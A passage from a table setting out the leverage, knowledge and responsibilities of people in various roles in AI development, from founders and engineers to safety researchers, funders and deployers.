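| Founder or chief executive | Can delay a release, end a project or offer terms to competitors | Can ask anyone in the company, but may hear mostly good news | Say publicly what would make the company stop; reward people who bring warnings; tell victims promptly and pay them |
| Senior researcher | Hard to replace, and colleagues may follow | Often knows what the next model may do before the public does | Say in public what they say in private; refuse reckless projects; protect junior colleagues who object |
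| Junior engineer | Little alone, more with others | Knows one part well and may not know what it is for | Ask what the work is for; report problems; refuse clearly wrongful tasks; join colleagues who object |
| Safety researcher | Ranges from giving advice to blocking a release | Knows the model's failures best | Report bad results plainly; never vouch for a model she thinks unsafe; decide in advance when to leave |
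| Funder | Greatest before handing over the money | Depends on what they ask | Investigate first; attach safety conditions; use votes and influence; stop funding if nothing changes |
| Deployer | Can limit, monitor or switch off the product | Sees how people use it, but not how the developer trained it | Act on complaints; suspend abusive users; warn the developer; help the people harmed |
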